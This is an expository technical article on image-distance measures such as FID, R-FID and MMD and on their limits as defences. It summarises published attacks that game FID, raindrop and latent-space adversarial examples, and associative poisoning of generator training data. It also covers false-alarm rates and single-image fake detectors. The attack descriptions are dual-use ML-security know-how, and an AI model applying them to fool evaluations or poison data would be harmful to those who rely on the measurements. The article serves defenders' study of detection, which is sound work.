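The altered photographs looked identical to the originals, yet their FID on ImageNet was thousands of times that of the noise. To discredit an FID-based alarm, someone could use such changes to make it reject photographs that no one had meaningfully edited.

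The noise images made by Alfarra and colleagues are harder to detect than Chen's. Chen's noise matched the mean and covariance of the reference embeddings, and ZID detected the remaining differences. Alfarra and colleagues matched embeddings one by one, which brings the whole distribution close to the genuine one. If the match were exact, the two sets of embeddings would be identical, and MMD, MIND, ZID and every other comparison of them would show no difference. Detecting the noise would then require examining the pixels or using another network.

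### What a robust network changes

Alfarra and colleagues proposed R-FID, which keeps the FID formula but replaces Inception with a version trained on adversarial examples. They trained two such networks, and scores from the one trained on larger perturbations were harder to manipulate.

With that network, changes of at most 0.01 raised the distance on ImageNet to only 4.5, compared with 7,929 for ordinary FID. Noise images optimised against R-FID scored 340 instead of 1.05, so the attack no longer gave noise a score similar to that of photographs. R-FID also rose steadily when Alfarra and colleagues blurred photographs or added random noise.

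Robust training may also help expose generated images. StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces portraits, had an FID of 2.65 from the face photographs it was trained on. Its R-FID was 113.8, while the R-FID between two halves of the real photographs was 0.006. This gap is large, but it comes from one generator and a reference set that exactly matches its subject matter.

Larger perturbations still raised R-FID, to 264.6 when the permitted change was 0.03 (just under the usual bound of 8/255) and to 960.7 when it was 0.08. Alfarra and colleagues measured 198.3 after adding strong random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a small, carefully chosen change could raise R-FID more than a much larger random one. But the attacked images changed in ways related to their visible content, which makes this manipulation easier for a person to notice.

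R-FID also does not fix the first weakness, because it still compares only means and covariances. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend a similar effort to improve the statistic.

The drop from 7,929 to 4.5 makes the score harder to manipulate, but it also makes the adversarially altered photographs harder to detect.

### Manipulation by choosing images

A manipulator can lower FID without altering any image, by choosing which generated images to include. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*. They traced the problem to Inception's training. Inception computes its class scores from its embeddings in one simple step, so the embeddings mainly record features that help tell the ImageNet classes apart.

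In portraits, FID depends mostly on areas outside the face, partly because ImageNet has no class for people or faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that Inception assigned portraits to classes such as "seat belt" and "bow tie", and that FID was most sensitive to the areas where those objects usually appear. A set of generated portraits can therefore get a lower FID if apparent seat belts are about as common in it as in the real portraits, even if the faces are no more convincing.

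Selecting generated images so that Inception's top classes occurred as often as in the genuine set lowered FID by about 10%. Selecting 50,000 images from 250,000 generated candidates, with sampling probabilities tuned to reduce FID, lowered it by 42% to 72% across five collections (faces, cats, cars, places and dogs). For faces, FID dropped from 5.30 to 1.78.

The selected images looked no better than the rest, although an improvement of that size should be visible. The favoured and rejected images included realistic pictures and visible failures in roughly equal proportions. KID was as vulnerable to the selection as FID, but the Fréchet distance fell by only 4% to 11% when computed with CLIP embeddings.

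Robust training may not prevent this manipulation, because selecting images does not perturb them and the network in R-FID also learned to recognise ImageNet classes. The CLIP figures suggest that a defender is more likely to notice it by comparing results from networks trained differently.

The same distortion of scores can arise by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, which was trained using a network pretrained to classify ImageNet images. The two models had similar FIDs on faces, but Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and its distance was much higher when computed with CLIP embeddings. The ImageNet network had probably guided the generator towards features that lower FID.

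### Realism and distance can move in opposite directions

Even without manipulation, a lower FID does not necessarily mean more convincing images. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) uses the term "sign reversal" for changes that improve individual images but raise the Fréchet distance. Stronger guidance and more sampling steps in a diffusion model can both have this effect.

Alfarra and colleagues found a similar pattern in StyleGAN2. Its truncation setting trades variety for quality by pulling every image towards an average one. Compared with no truncation, a setting of 0.7 produced faces with fewer artefacts but raised the FID from 2.65 to 21.8. FID penalises the loss of variety across the set, which someone looking at a single portrait cannot see. A detector based on distance scores may therefore miss a varied set of flawed fakes and flag a uniform set of good ones.

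The choice of network can also reverse the ranking. When Yang and colleagues trained a small generator to reduce its distance under SigLIP 2, its FID rose from 3.31 to 7.71, but its average distance ratio over six networks fell from 13.70 to 5.85. Its pictures also showed better object structure than those of the version trained on FID.

*AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for training that improves a generator's distances much faster under the networks used in training than under others. As a remedy, it adds a network that keeps learning during training and exposes differences that the fixed networks miss. The resulting generators scored better under both the training networks and the held-out ones, so a defender can rely even less on using an embedding that the generator wasn't trained against.

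## What a distance leaves undecided and which further criteria defenders need

A distance score helps a defender decide whether to trust a set of images, but it is not enough on its own. Even when nobody has deliberately manipulated the score, it can stay low after a successful attack or rise because the images came from a new camera. A few harmful images in a large set may hardly change it.

### Attacks that stay close to genuine images

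Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, made adversarial examples that look like photographs taken through a wet window. They trained a generator on 1,119 pairs of photographs, each showing one scene with and without raindrops on the glass. The generator takes a photograph without raindrops and 64 random numbers, and adds raindrops that vary with those numbers. The attack adjusts the numbers until a classifier mislabels the image. With full access to the classifier, it succeeded on 84% to 91% of images, depending on which of six networks it targeted. The drops are plainly visible, so the attack exceeds any small bound on pixel changes, but a person can still recognise the scene.

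To check how realistic their adversarial raindrop images were, Liu and colleagues split the genuine raindrop photographs into two halves of about 560 each. They made adversarial images from the dry versions of the first half and measured the FID between these and the second half. Over ten random splits, this FID averaged 34.03, while the FID between the two genuine halves averaged 33.28. The ratio of the two averaged 1.023. They concluded that adversarial and genuine raindrop images have almost the same distribution.

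The numbers do not support such a strong conclusion. Both halves of the genuine set come from one source, so the true distance between them is zero, and the 33.28 is FID's upward bias on small sets. That bias also depends on how varied the images are. If the generated raindrops vary less than real ones, their score would contain less bias, which could hide a real difference. The generator had also trained on the photographs later used as the reference set, which makes a close match easier.

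If the reference set contains only dry photographs, images with adversarial raindrops would probably lie far from it, but so would genuine photographs taken in the rain, which would cause false alarms. Adding rainy photographs to the set would reduce these false alarms but risk accepting the attack.

Real raindrops can also fool a classifier. Liu and colleagues sprayed water on a sheet of glass and moved it in front of a camera while filming pictures on a computer screen for five seconds each. At least one frame fooled the classifier for 54% of the pictures from a collection of Chinese road signs and 59% of those from a German one. The rates would be lower for single photographs, because a video counts if any of its frames fools the classifier. The frames are unaltered camera images, so they contain no tampering that a comparison with other photographs of the same kind could detect.

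Keeping generated images close to genuine ones limits the attack's strength. One training setting controls how much weight the generator's training gives to fooling a classifier relative to looking real. When Liu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 10, the attack succeeded more often, but the FID ratio rose from 1.023 to 1.180. The lowest setting still gave success rates of 84% to 91%, so staying close to genuine images did not lower the success rate much.

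### Whether FID suits adversarial examples

Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, argues that FID is the wrong measure for adversarial examples altogether. The paper describes an attack that uses the encoder and decoder from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator. The encoder compresses a photograph into a smaller array of numbers, the attack changes those numbers to increase the classifier's loss, and the decoder converts them back into a picture. In one example, the largest change to a pixel value was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the alteration was almost imperceptible. A bound on pixel changes cannot measure how visible such an attack is, so Zheng looked for a score that could.

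Zheng argues against using FID to grade adversarial examples. An attack aimed at Inception changes FID's embeddings directly, so the distance no longer reflects how different the pictures look. Zheng also considers it unfair to grade adversarial examples by scores that compare distributions, because an adversarial example looks like its original but falls outside the original distribution. The paper gives no FID measurements.

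Alfarra and colleagues imperceptibly altered photographs to move their Inception embeddings, and the altered photographs had an FID in the thousands. A researcher who used FID to grade how well an attack preserves a picture's appearance would wrongly conclude that these pictures had changed greatly. A defender, who wants to detect the alteration, benefits from a score that rises even when people see no change.

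Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) partly test this case in *Deceptive Diffusion*, because they took their embeddings from the same classifier they attacked. They altered 60,000 handwritten digits by a Euclidean distance of at most 2 each and fooled the classifier on 51,918 of them. They then trained a diffusion model on the successful attacks, labelled with the correct digits. They used the model to generate 100 new images of each digit, and the classifier assigned 93.6% of these a label other than the requested one. The generated images have no unaltered originals.

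Beerens and colleagues compared the sets with genuine digits by computing a Fréchet distance for each digit from 128 features and averaging the ten results. They also trained models on data in which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the digits were adversarial. The distance rose with every increase, and the classifier's accuracy on the generated digits fell roughly in proportion. Attacking the network that supplies the embeddings therefore raised the distance, which could still be used for detection. This fits the success that Gao and colleagues had with the attacked classifier's own embeddings.

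Digits generated by the model trained only on adversarial digits were about as far from genuine digits as the attacked digits were. Beerens and colleagues take this as a sign that the model imitates the attack well, but two sets of images can be equally far from a third and still be far from each other. The similar scores do show that the distance is limited as evidence, since it was nearly the same for real digits with small perturbations and for wholly generated ones.

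An attack aimed at another network may or may not move the Inception embeddings. In Zheng's experiments, an attack on one classifier lowered its accuracy from 83.7% to 2.0% and lowered the accuracy of a second network, which it had not targeted, from 83.4% to 39.0%. Changes that mislead several networks probably move the embeddings of others too, but that does not guarantee that a set of such images will have an unusually high FID.

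### Distance and harm

A defender usually cares about a distance because a high value might mean that a classifier will fail. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) tested a related idea about purification, in which a diffusion model cleans each image before classification. The idea is that purification helps by bringing attacked images closer to the distribution of clean ones. If this were the whole explanation, purifiers that left a smaller distance between the two would always protect the classifier better.

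They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs within the usual bound of 8/255 and ran three types of purifier for 10 to 150 steps. DDPM adds noise to the image and then removes it, with fresh randomness at each step. The reverse-only version skips the noise-adding stage, and DDIM removes noise without fresh randomness. For each setting, the table gives the FID between purified and clean images and the classifier's accuracy under attack. For the accuracy figures, the attacker knew in advance which random numbers the purifier would use.

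| Purifier | Steps | FID to clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 10 | 0.245 | 0.1% |
| DDPM | 150 | 0.139 | 35.3% |
| Reverse-only | 20 | 0.150 | 3.5% |
| Reverse-only | 150 | 0.201 | 43.0% |
| DDIM | 100 | 0.145 | 10.9% |
| DDIM | 150 | 0.148 | 15.6% |

Yuezhang and Wei computed FID from 768 features instead of the usual 2,048, so their values are small and comparable only with one another. The most robust setting had a higher FID than several that gave little protection. Increasing the reverse-only purifier's steps from 20 to 150 raised both FID and accuracy. Yuezhang and Wei conclude that FID does not consistently rise or fall with robustness and is not a reliable indicator of it.

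FID is still informative. Across all 15 settings, its rank correlation with accuracy is about −0.6, so a lower distance tended to go with better protection. A defender who picked the purifier with the lowest FID would have got the second most robust one. But a defender who used the same rule to choose between the two reverse-only purifiers in the table would have picked the less robust one, which left the classifier right on only 3.5% of attacked images.

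Purification with DDPM at 100 steps also lowered the FID between the attacked and clean sets, even though it raised the average Euclidean distance between an attacked image and its original from 1.08 to 3.64. A distributional distance does not depend on which purified image came from which original, so it can fall even when every image has moved further from its original.

The compression rate predicted robustness much better. It compares how far apart two nearly identical images are before and after purification, with the random noise held fixed. At a rate of 0.18, a small difference shrinks to 18% of its size, which leaves an attacker's perturbation less able to push the image across a class boundary. Sorting the 15 settings by compression rate puts their accuracies almost perfectly in order. The rate depends on what happens close to each image, which a comparison of two whole sets does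 not capture.

Medical images provide similar evidence. Konz and colleagues used six programs to convert scans from one type to another, then ran diagnostic software on the results. If a distance tracked harm perfectly, its correlation with the software's performance would be −1. The average correlation was −0.17 for FID and for KID, −0.08 for CMMD and −0.43 for their own radiomic distance. With six programs per collection, these averages are rough. Results also differed in some collections. For example, blurring or sharpening abdominal scans barely affected software that outlines the liver but greatly raised every distance except FID.

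### A reference set that contains the attack

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack on a generator's training data. The attacker changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each one occurs. In one collection of celebrity portraits, 45% of the people had high cheekbones and 42% were men, but only 13% were men with high cheekbones. The attacker replaced women with high cheekbones with men who had them, and men without high cheekbones with women who also lacked them. Afterwards every man had high cheekbones, but the totals were still 45% and 42%.

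This extreme version replaced 58% of the images. One generator trained on the altered data produced images in which the two features had a correlation of 0.44, compared with −0.14 for generators trained on the original data. For another pair of features, an open mouth and lipstick, controlling 10% of the training data was enough to cause a statistically significant change.

Mohus and colleagues used FID as one check of whether a victim would notice the poisoning. They measured the distance between each generator's output and its own training set, which was poisoned for the poisoned generators. A generator that reproduces the false association matches this reference set, so we can't expect the check to reveal the attack. They describe the scores of clean and poisoned generators as nearly identical. However, their significance tests found a difference in three of the six set-ups with yes-or-no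 features. Poisoning raised FID in two of these and lowered it in the third. They point out that a real victim would have no clean generators for comparison.

FID's formula can detect a change of this kind if the reference set is clean. Take two features that each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both sets. Suppose that they are uncorrelated in the reference set and have a correlation of 0.44 in the suspect set. Along the direction in which both features rise together, the variance is 1.44 instead of 1. Along the direction in which one rises as the other falls, it is 0.56. The FID is the sum of the squared differences in standard deviation:

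(√1.44 − 1)² + (√0.56 − 1)² ≈ 0.040 + 0.063 = 0.103

Shifting the mean of one feature by 0.32 standard deviations would give the same distance. If the reference set had the same false correlation, the distance would be zero. Real embeddings have thousands of features, and cheekbones may affect them only slightly, so the change could still be too small to notice.

Mohus and colleagues propose a defence that measures the association between every pair of labelled features and flags the most extreme pairs. A small trusted set or an expert can then help decide which associations are suspicious. The method requires labels, which many collections lack, and some innocent associations are stronger than anything an attacker would add. But unlike a single distance, it gives the defender something to investigate, such as the fact that no man in the collection has low cheekbones.

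### Innocent changes that raise the distance

Blurring, resizing, compression or a different mix of subjects can raise a distance without any attack. In experiments by Grosse and colleagues, blurring raised the distance more than a gradient attack did.

Changing the scanner can have an equally clear effect. Konz and colleagues used breast MRI scans from GE machines as the reference set and scored other scans by how far their features lay from the reference average. With radiomic features, the score separated Siemens scans from GE scans perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. With features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, the AUROC was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. If a hospital bought a Siemens scanner, a detector using radiomic features would therefore raise many alarms, while one using the network's features would raise almost none.

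The alarms would be useful to the hospital, because software can be less accurate on scans from a different manufacturer. Software trained on GE scans outlined the breast with an overlap score of 0.88 on other GE scans, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.75 on Siemens scans. Still, it would be wrong to treat the scans as evidence of tampering, since the distance cannot distinguish tampering from a change of scanner.

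Defenders can reduce false alarms from harmless changes by broadening the reference set to cover every scanner, file format and subject they expect. This works when the expected changes are few and known in advance, but it also widens the reference distribution, so an altered image has more genuine images to resemble. Defenders can instead keep a separate reference set for each scanner or source. Each set is then smaller, so chance variation makes small differences harder to detect.

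### Small shares of foreign images

Most contaminated sets consist largely of genuine images. Suppose a share p of the suspect set is foreign and the rest comes from the same source as the reference set. Let a be the average similarity between two genuine images, b between two foreign images, and c between a genuine image and a foreign one. If the whole suspect set were foreign, its squared MMD from the reference set would be a + b − 2c.

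Two images drawn from the mixed set are both genuine with probability (1 − p)², both foreign with probability p², and of different kinds with probability 2p(1 − p). Their average similarity is

(1 − p)²a + p²b + 2p(1 − p)c

The average similarity between a reference image and a suspect image is (1 − p)a + pc. The squared MMD of the mixed set is therefore

a + (1 − p)²a + p²b + 2p(1 − p)c − 2[(1 − p)a + pc] = p²(a + b − 2c)

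Dilution weakens SAMMD and every other MMD test because of the factor p². To reach the same power, a test needs about 100 times as many images when 10% of them are foreign as when all of them are, and about 10,000 times as many when 1% are.

Suppose a test needs 200 images per set to detect a suspect set that is entirely foreign. If only 10% of the suspect images are foreign, it needs 20,000 per set, including 2,000 foreign images in the suspect set. At 1%, it needs two million per set, including 20,000 foreign images. An attacker can therefore insert more foreign images without detection by spreading them through a larger collection. The reference set must also grow, because adding suspect images does not reduce the chance variation in the reference images.

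A better kernel reduces the starting figure of 200, but for any fixed kernel the factor p² remains. Fewer images are needed when foreign images have a trait that genuine ones never have, since a single image with that trait reveals the contamination. If 1% of a collection is foreign, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one foreign image. Checking 300 images for a reliable trait can therefore detect contamination that would otherwise require comparing millions, but it requires a detector that examines images individually and almost never raises a false alarm.

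### False alarms when foreign images are rare

Judging images one at a time avoids dilution but makes false alarms more important. Suppose that 1% of the images uploaded to a service are fake, and that a detector flags 95% of fakes and 5% of genuine images. Out of 10,000 uploads, 100 are fake and 9,900 are genuine. The detector flags 95 fakes and 495 genuine images, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

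p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

where p is the share of fakes, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Catching more fakes would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 100, the share would be only 17%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to 49%, and lowering the rate to 0.1% would raise it to 91%. If fakes were ten times rarer, at 0.1% of uploads, fewer than 2% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

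A second check can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two detectors with the original error rates and independent errors would both flag about 90 of the 100 fakes and about 25 of the 9,900 genuine images, so 78% of the joint alarms would be correct. In practice, the same cause often misleads both detectors. If heavy compression makes a photograph look synthetic to both, the second alarm adds little evidence. Checks that rely on different kinds of evidence, such as pixel content and file history, are more likely to err independently.

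Tests on whole sets have the same problem. If a company tests 1,000 batches a day at a threshold of 0.05 and 10 of them contain an attack, it should expect about 50 false alarms from the 990 clean batches. Each could lead the company to delay or discard a whole batch of genuine images.

### Criteria to add to the distance

A defender needs a false-alarm rate measured on genuine images like those the detector will be used on. Konz and colleagues set an alarm threshold that 5% of the reference scans exceeded. On new scans of the same type from four collections, the radiomic detector's false-alarm rates were 0%, 5%, 8% and 15%. At a rate of 15%, only 6% of the alarms in the upload example would be correct. Permutation tests control false alarms when both sets of images come from the same source, but they cannot correct for a change of source. The defender therefore has to measure the rate again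 whenever the scanner, camera or software changes.

After an alarm, defenders also have to find the particular images that caused it. They can narrow the search by dividing the collection by uploader, supplier or date and testing each part. If 100 foreign images in a collection of 10,000 all came from one account, they make up 1% of the collection but may make up all of that account's uploads, in which case other images no longer dilute them. This fails if the attacker uses many accounts or if each account has too few images for a test. It also requires more tests, so each needs a stricter threshold. Testing 100 honest accounts at a significance level of 0.05 would produce about five false alarms. An upload filter has to score each image individually from the start.

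A distance cannot show what caused a difference between image sets, so defenders need other evidence. They can first test innocent explanations by putting genuine images through the suspected compression program or scanner and measuring how far the images move. If they move as far as the suspect set did, the distance gives no further reason to suspect an attack. If they do not, defenders still have to look for traces of a perturbation or a generator, because the two call for different responses. An adversarially edited scan of a real patient may still be useful after cleaning, whereas a generated scan contains no reliable information about any patient.

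To assess harm, defenders need to measure performance on the downstream task. The simplest way is to have people label a random sample of the suspect images and count the classifier's mistakes. Suppose that a classifier normally gets 5% of images wrong, and that 20% of a suspect set consists of adversarial examples that always fool it. In a sample of 100, it should make about 24 mistakes instead of 5, which is a clear increase. If only 1% of the set is adversarial, the expected number is about 6, which is too close to 5 to distinguish in a sample of that size. A low average error can also hide serious harm if the few adversarial images are the ones that matter, such as scans of patients with cancer.

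When defenders run test attacks of their own, they have the originals and the correct labels, so they can measure harm and visibility together. Zheng proposes a score for this purpose. Leaving out two small constants, one that prevents division by zero and one that keeps the logarithm defined when an attack removes all accuracy, it is

SDM = −ln(1 − ΔAcc) / ΔS

ΔAcc is the fraction of the classifier's accuracy that the attack removes. ΔS is the fraction by which the attack reduces structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures are in local brightness, contrast and pattern. If an attack cuts accuracy from 80% to 20%, ΔAcc is 0.75, and if it cuts similarity by a fifth, ΔS is 0.2 and the score is 1.39/0.2, or about 6.9. A higher score means a greater accuracy loss relative to the visible change. The score helps defenders choose which attacks to prepare for, but they cannot compute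 it for a suspect image without the original.

An attacker who knows which statistic a defender relies on can target it, so results against uninformed attackers do not show how well a defence will hold up against informed ones. In the purification experiments by Yuezhang and Wei, the classifier was right on 71.9% of attacked images when DDPM ran for 100 steps and the attacker did not know the purifier's random numbers. Averaging the attack over 15 random draws reduced this to 59.3%, and knowing the numbers in advance reduced it to 23.7%. Real attackers would rarely know the numbers, so accuracy against a capable attacker probably lies between 23.7% and 59.3%.

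## Scoring one image against a reference set

An upload filter must judge each picture as it arrives, so its suspect set contains one image. Some methods still use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) in this case. *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Shuhai Zhang, Feng Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies it to adversarial examples, and *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (Boxuan Zhang, Jianing Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to generated images.

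### What the MMD becomes for one image

The unbiased MMD estimate divides by n(n − 1), where n is the number of suspect images, so it does not exist for n = 1. Single-image methods use a biased version that also pairs each image with itself. For R reference images x₁ to x_R and one suspect image y, it is

MMD² = (1/R²) Σ(i,j) k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(y, y) − (2/R) Σᵢ k(xᵢ, y)

The first term depends only on the reference images, so it is the same for every suspect image. With a Gaussian kernel, k(y, y) is always 1. If C is the sum of these two constants, then

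MMD² = C − 2 · (average similarity of y to the reference images)

A detector that flags y when the score exceeds a threshold τ therefore flags every image whose average similarity to the reference set is below (C − τ)/2.

Suppose two reference images have one-number embeddings 0 and 1, and the bandwidth is 1. Then C is about 1.80. A suspect image at 0.5 has an average similarity of 0.88 and a score of 0.04, while one at 3 has an average similarity of 0.07 and a score of 1.66.

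The average similarity is also, up to a constant factor, a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each reference image and averages the curves' heights at y. The detector therefore flags images that lie where reference images are sparse. Whether a region is sparse depends on how the method represents images, and both methods learn part of that representation from known fakes.

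### What a single image cannot show

As before, let a, b and c be the average similarities between two genuine images, between two foreign images, and between a genuine image and a foreign one. With a large reference set, genuine images score 1 − a on average and foreign images score 1 + a − 2c, a difference of 2(a − c). The squared MMD between a set of genuine images and a set of foreign images is a + b − 2c, which equals 2(a − c) + (b − a). The single-image score therefore omits b − a, which measures how much more similar foreign images are to each other than genuine images are.

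This loss can make generated images score lower than genuine ones. Suppose genuine embeddings follow a standard normal distribution and a generator always produces an image with embedding 0. With a bandwidth of 1, a is 0.577, b is 1 and c is 0.707. The squared MMD between large sets is 0.163, so a test on enough images would detect the generator. But each generated image scores 0.26 lower than the average genuine one, because its embedding is where genuine embeddings are most common.

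A two-sample test with a characteristic kernel will detect any fixed difference between two distributions if both sets grow large enough. When scoring one image, only the reference set can grow. Adding reference images makes the density estimate more precise but adds no evidence about the suspect image.

The published scores also have no p-values. A defender could compute one by scoring each of the R + 1 images (the R reference images and the suspect) against the others and ranking the suspect's score. With 3,000 reference images, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/3,001. Setting the threshold from the scores of held-out genuine images works similarly. Both procedures control false alarms only for genuine images from the same source, and neither guarantees that the detector will catch any edited or generated images.

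### Patches and the learned projection in MDMF

Boxuan Zhang and colleagues argue that recent generators leave small local flaws, while an embedding of the whole image mostly reflects what it depicts. Their method, MDMF, therefore examines patches of the image.

MDMF takes a 224 by 224 pixel crop and uses DINOv2, with its weights fixed, to embed small patches. It pools these embeddings into a 7 by 7 grid, so each of the 49 resulting embeddings covers 32 by 32 pixels and contains 1,024 numbers. A small trainable network, the projection, then reduces each embedding to one number between −1 and 1. The paper calls these numbers patch forensic signatures. MDMF applies a Gaussian kernel to the resulting lists of 49 numbers, one per crop.

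The kernel compares each patch in one image with the patch at the same position in another, so rearranging an image's patches would change its score. Each image is a single point in a 49-dimensional space, although the paper describes the method as comparing distributions of patches.

Training adjusts the projection and the bandwidth on batches of genuine and generated images to maximise estimated test power, the ratio that SAMMD also uses. This objective rewards a large MMD between sets, including the b − a part that the single-image score omits. Training can therefore increase this objective partly by making generated images more alike, which does not help to flag them one at a time.

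The program compares each suspect image with about 3,000 genuine ones. For ImageNet, these were three training photographs from each class. Increasing the number of genuine images from 1,000 to 10,000 changed the average AUROC by only about 0.001, so the density estimate was already precise enough.

### The sparse-defect assumption

The theory behind MDMF assumes that a patch embedding in a generated image is

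e = u + a · s · μ

Here u is the embedding a genuine image would have, and μ is the effect of a flaw. The variable a is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise, and s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Flaws in opposite directions cancel on average, so the mean embedding stays the same but the embeddings spread out more. A curved projection can turn that extra spread into a shift of the mean.

Suppose each patch has one feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In generated images, one patch in ten has a flaw that adds or subtracts 2. If the program squares the feature in each patch and then averages over 49 patches, these flaws raise the expected result from 1 to 1.4. If it averages first and then squares, the expected result rises by only 0.4/49, or about 0.008.

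Boxuan Zhang and colleagues prove that examining patches separately makes the shift about K times as large as averaging them first, where K is the number of patches. The practical advantage is smaller because averaging also reduces chance variation. In the example, the flaws shift the patchwise result by about 2 standard deviations and the pooled result by about 0.3, so the advantage is sevenfold rather than 49-fold. They add in the appendix that very small patches may contain weaker evidence of a flaw, so there should be a best patch size.

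The experiments only weakly support that prediction. Over five training runs, the average AUROC was 0.945 with 16-pixel patches, 0.950 with 32-pixel patches and 0.946 with 56-pixel patches. Runs with the same patch size differed by up to 0.013.

According to a further theorem, generated images will have a higher MMD than genuine ones if the shift exceeds an error term proportional to √(1/M + 1/N), for M reference images and N test images. With N = 1, this term stays above a fixed size however many reference images there are. The theorem also uses the unbiased estimate of MMD, which requires at least two test images.

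Genuine images have an average score of 1 − a, so a defender should set the threshold relative to that average or use a percentile of genuine scores. The paper instead infers from this theorem that genuine images have scores near zero, and suggests setting the threshold at a small multiple of their standard deviation.

### Cats, dogs and the contribution of each part

Boxuan Zhang and colleagues tested whether detectors learn the subject of a picture instead of traces of generation. They trained two detectors on 18,000 real cat images and 18,000 generated dog images, then tested both on 200 real dog images and 200 generated cat images. A detector that had learned to separate cats from dogs would label the real dogs as generated and the generated cats as real. The detector that used one embedding for the whole image did much worse on this test than on real cats and generated dogs, while the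 performance of the detector that used patches remained stable.

The result supports using patches, but it does not test the MMD, because the patch detector combined its 49 numbers through a small trained network and learned from an ordinary classification loss. All the generated images in the experiment came from ProGAN, an early GAN.

An experiment on ImageNet separated the two ingredients. The table gives the average AUROC over nine generators.

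| Image representation | Training objective | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One embedding for the whole image | Classification loss | 0.901 |
| One embedding for the whole image | MMD | 0.865 |
| Patches | Classification loss | 0.932 |
| Patches | MMD | 0.957 |

The MMD helped only in combination with patches. Its contribution is also less certain than it appears from the table, because the AUROC of 0.957 is the best of five training runs, which ranged from 0.946 to 0.957. A simpler method classified each patch separately and counted how many looked generated. Its AUROC was 0.944 with the best cut-off for a patch, just below the worst MDMF run, but fell to 0.867 with a poor one. MDMF needs no such cut-off, which may be more useful than its small lead in AUROC.

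### Results on unfamiliar generators

Boxuan Zhang and colleagues tested MDMF on several benchmarks, mostly with images from generators not used in its training. The table compares MDMF with the best average result among the competing detectors.

| Benchmark | Source of generated training images | Measure | MDMF | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nine generators | ProGAN | AUROC | 0.957 | 0.938 |
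| LSUN-Bedroom, seven generators | ProGAN | AUROC | 0.934 | 0.920 |
| GenImage, eight generators | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Accuracy | 91.0% | 90.1% |
| LDMFakeDetect, nine generators | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | AUROC | 0.778 | 0.741 |
| WildRF, three social networks | Reddit posts | Accuracy | 78.6% | 68.3% |

The averages hide large differences between generators. After training on ProGAN, MDMF scored at least 0.988 on the three GANs and two transformer-based generators in the ImageNet test, but between 0.889 and 0.946 on the four diffusion models. On bedroom pictures from ADM, one of those four, it scored only 0.747.

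LDMFakeDetect is the hardest of the AUROC benchmarks and includes more recent generators, such as FLUX. On this benchmark, MDMF scored 0.801 on FLUX, 0.681 on Midjourney and 0.629 on Playground. MDMF leads on average but not on every generator; on aMUSEd, it scored 0.857 and a competitor scored 0.997. The training images for this benchmark were real photographs paired with reconstructions made by Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, so the real and fake sets showed the same scenes.

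WildRF contains pictures that people posted on Reddit, X and Facebook between 2017 and 2024, with whatever compression and editing they had undergone. MDMF correctly labelled 77.8% of the pictures from Reddit, 77.7% from X and 80.4% from Facebook. It did clearly better than the competing methods but still mislabelled about one picture in five.

The accuracy figures are also optimistic because, for each evaluation, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated the same images they used to measure accuracy. A defender has to set the threshold before seeing the suspect images.

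AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold, but it does not show how a detector performs at the low false-alarm rates that matter when fakes are rare. If the scores of genuine and generated images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.957 would catch about 54% of generated images while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.778 would catch about 11%.

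### Compression and unusual photographs

The same researchers compressed, blurred or added noise to the ImageNet test images but left the reference set unchanged. JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered MDMF's AUROC from 0.957 to 0.914. The strongest blur lowered it to 0.812, and the strongest noise to 0.818. F-ConV, the best competitor on ImageNet, scored lower in all three cases, at 0.884, 0.727 and 0.718.

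These figures provide little information about false alarms at a fixed threshold, because the researchers altered the genuine and generated test images in the same way. If compression raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but many more genuine photographs would exceed the old threshold.

The genuine images that MDMF rated most suspicious point to this problem. Boxuan Zhang and colleagues ranked 50,000 genuine ImageNet images by score and examined some of the highest, which included a macaw in front of heavily compressed foliage, an impressionist painting of a cat, a blurry brown bear and a black-and-white film photograph of a school bus. The researchers conclude that the score measures how unusual an image's local statistics are, whether the cause is a generator or something else. One would expect this of a density estimate.

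### The expected perturbation score

Shuhai Zhang and colleagues represent an image using gradients estimated by a diffusion model. At each noise level t, the model estimates ∇log p_t(x), where p_t is the probability density of genuine images with that much noise added. This gradient, called the score, has one number for each pixel value, which shows how to change that value to make the noisy image more probable.

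Earlier work measured the length of this gradient at one noise level. Adversarial images tend to have longer gradients, but their lengths overlap with those of clean images, and the result depends heavily on the noise level. Against one attack on ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.479 at noise step 1, 0.883 at step 20 and 0.596 at step 100.

The expected perturbation score (EPS) averages the gradient over many levels:

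S(x) = average over t of ∇log p_t(x_t)

where x_t is the image x with noise of level t. The program uses the first 20 of 1,000 steps for CIFAR-10 and the first 50 for ImageNet. The detector, EPS-AD, computes S for the suspect image and for a set of genuine ones, then calculates the single-image MMD between them. Its kernel compares the EPS vectors both directly and after a trained network has processed them.

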